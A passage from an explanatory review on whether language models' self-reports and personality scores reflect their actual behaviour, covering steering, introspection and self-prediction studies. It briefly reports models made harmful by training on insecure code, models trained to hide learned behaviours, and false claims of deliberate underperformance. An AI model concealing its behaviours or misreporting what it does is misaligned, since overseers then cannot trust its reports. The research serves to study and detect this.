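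On a rating scale, the models that chose the safe system still rated themselves as somewhat misaligned, at 0.28 to 0.41 compared with 0.04 for the original model. Vaugrante and colleagues found a similar score, 0.36, after training on insecure code. So the two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest, and part of the difference in those conclusions comes from how the researchers asked the models about themselves.

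Even the self-reports that matched behaviour don't require a model to know anything about itself. Weckauff and colleagues point out that a model that has taken on the role of a malicious assistant can answer as such an assistant would. Unlike Macbeth's random weights, this role is familiar from much existing text. In a preliminary analysis of the models' internal activity, the researchers also found that harmful behaviour and self-assessment lay along nearly unrelated directions in every model, including those whose self-reports matched their behaviour. If so, training changed two separate things, and in three of the six cases it changed one much more than the other.

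### Shifting a trait inside the model

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) calls a self-description grounded if it would change when the internal state it describes changes. If a model calls itself a language model because it was trained to, its answer is accurate but not grounded. Lindsey tested grounding by adding the activity pattern for a concept, such as text in capitals, to a Claude model's internal activity and asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time.

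Other researchers have steered personality traits in a similar way. If one internal trait produces both a model's questionnaire answers and its ordinary replies, steering it should change both.

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B complete the 50-item IPIP questionnaire as 406 fictional characters, such as Tony Soprano. They then recorded the model's internal activity while it answered ordinary requests in character. For each trait, they fitted *s* = *w*·*a* + *b*, where *s* is the trait score, *a* is the average activity for characters with that score, and the vector *w* is the direction of the trait.

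When the researchers steered the model along the extraversion direction, the statements it picked to describe itself changed from "I don't talk a lot" to "I am the life of the party". Its open answers, such as what it would say to an unhappy customer, barely changed. If the prompt already described an extraverted character, steering didn't change the choice of statements either. But the researchers judged the open answers only by reading them, and half of the statements came from the questionnaire they had used to find the direction, so the direction may partly be specific to filling in that questionnaire.

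Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, found much stronger effects on open answers in 14 smaller models. For each trait, they collected 500 first-person statements expressing it and 500 expressing its opposite. Their steering vector was half the difference between the model's average activity on the two sets. The steered models answered questions such as what they would do if they saw children throwing rocks at a tied-up dog.

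The trait showed more clearly in the answers as the researchers steered more strongly. In 89 per cent of these tests, a straight line explained at least 85 per cent of the variation. Steering usually worked best in the middle layers, and it worked better the more often they applied it during an answer. Neither pattern held for the models' answers to a 120-item personality questionnaire.

The two studies had opposite results on which kind of answer is easier to steer, but in both, questionnaire answers and open answers responded differently. This counts against a single internal trait that controls both. The comparison is still a poor test of behaviour, because the models in the second study began every open answer with "I would", which makes these answers another kind of self-report. Blas and colleagues also used a classifier that mostly measured style to find the best settings. Steering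 one trait changed others too, and the link seen in humans between conscientiousness and low neuroticism appeared in only one of the 13 models they checked for it.

### Tendencies that nobody installed on purpose

Blandfort and Pawar found that released models' predictions about themselves were no more accurate than predictions about AI agents in general. Each evaluation measures how often a model does something under many different conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, the conditions are academic subjects, and the model has to predict in which subjects it gives in more often.

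A model could fail this test because there is nothing particular to know about it. To check, Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of a model's behaviour is specific to that model:

share = 1 − (*r* / *c*)²

Here *r* is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the others, and *c* is the highest correlation that the noise in the data allows. If *r* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.9, the share is 0.56. The share ranged from about 0.04 for answering factual questions to 0.97 for following company policy as an agent, so in some evaluations much of the model's behaviour could not be predicted from the average of the others.

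The models still showed almost no knowledge specific to themselves. When they saw the exact test questions, their predictions correlated at 0.27 with their own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour. The other models' average behaviour predicted a model's behaviour much better (0.53). The three leading models were not detectably better than the smaller ones at describing themselves.

Asking a model about itself may be part of the problem. When the researchers asked models how often they would do something, 72 per cent of the answers were exactly zero, compared with 49 per cent when the question was about a typical AI assistant. Questions about "you" often produced a policy statement, such as "I would not", instead of an estimate. Questionnaire items are also about "you" or "I", so they may prompt policy statements too.

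Blandfort and Pawar then tried to train self-knowledge into four models. They measured acquiescence in 151 categories of yes-or-no questions and trained each model on records of its own answers. In new categories, the correlation between the models' predictions of their own acquiescence and the measured values rose from 0.76 to 0.95 in Gemma 4 31B and from −0.17 to 0.72 in DeepSeek V4 Flash. But the training also changed how the models answered, especially Llama 3.3 70B, whose self-descriptions partly reflected its behaviour before training. The improvement did not extend broadly to other behaviours.

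Blandfort and Pawar also repeated the training from *Looking Inward*. Llama's accuracy at predicting features of single answers rose from 45.8 to 73.6 per cent, but the correlation between its general self-reports and its behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. They suggest that a model can predict a single answer because it computes that answer internally, but that it never computes, at any one moment, how often it gives in across many conversations. Questionnaire items are mostly about general tendencies like this.

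Macbeth's weights are also general tendencies, and GPT-4o reported them moderately well. One likely reason is that the training focused on a few attributes of one kind of choice, and the question then named those attributes. A model's patience with customers doesn't come from such narrow training, and questionnaires cover it only in general terms.

### Getting models to report what they have learned

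Models do much worse when researchers ask open questions about their habits. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models to name an unusual behaviour that training had added, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context. Three sizes of Qwen3 named the behaviour less than 10 per cent of the time, and the largest did no better than the smallest.

Shenoy and colleagues then made many copies of a model, trained a different known behaviour into each, and trained one adapter to make all the copies describe their own behaviour. With such an adapter, the smallest Qwen3 model described new behaviours correctly 37.7 per cent of the time and the largest 77.3 per cent. They also applied the adapter for Llama 3.3 70B to 56 models that other researchers had trained to hide what they had learned, and 50 of these gave a correct description at least some of the time.

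So models can contain usable information about their own behaviour that they don't report when asked. But an adapter can also produce false reports. In 15.8 per cent of their answers in one test, comparable models that didn't deliberately underperform said that they did.

The adapters were also worse at detecting older behaviours, which matter more for a released model. The model described a behaviour in 22 to 26 per cent of its answers when the researchers added it after training the adapter, but in 8 to 10 per cent when it had been there from the start.

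### From an installed trait to a Big Five score

Experiments that train a new trait into a model show that training on behaviour alone can change how the model describes itself. For example, a developer who trained an assistant on thousands of patient replies might get a model that calls itself patient because it is patient. Not every self-report can therefore be dismissed as memorised text.

But these experiments work because the researchers rule out every other way the model could get the right answer, and those other ways are available to a released model. A score of 4.5 for agreeableness could still come from the published scoring key or from a self-description learned in post-training. The experiments show that a model's answers can be linked to its behaviour, but not that this particular score depends on such a link.

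A researcher could test whether a specific questionnaire reflects a trained trait by training two copies of a model on customer service chats, one with patient replies and one with curt replies, after removing any words that describe character. Both copies would then answer the published agreeableness items and new ones. If the copies treated customers differently but both still scored 4.5 on the published items, those items would not be measuring the difference. If their scores differed only on the new items, a likely reason would be that the model had memorised the published ones.

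Vaugrante and colleagues came close to this test when they gave their GPT-4.1 models a revised version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire at each stage of training. They scaled the scores so that −0.5 is the moral outlook the original models mostly ascribed to themselves and 0.5 is the opposite.

| Training data | Original models | After harmful training | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
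| Trivia | −0.17 | 0.09 | −0.30 |
| Code | −0.17 | −0.29 | −0.12 |

Training models on false trivia moved their scores on the published questionnaire in the expected direction. Training them on insecure code moved the scores the opposite way, even though it made their behaviour more harmful and they rated themselves as more harmful when asked simpler, direct questions. The researchers attribute this partly to ambiguous items in the questionnaire.
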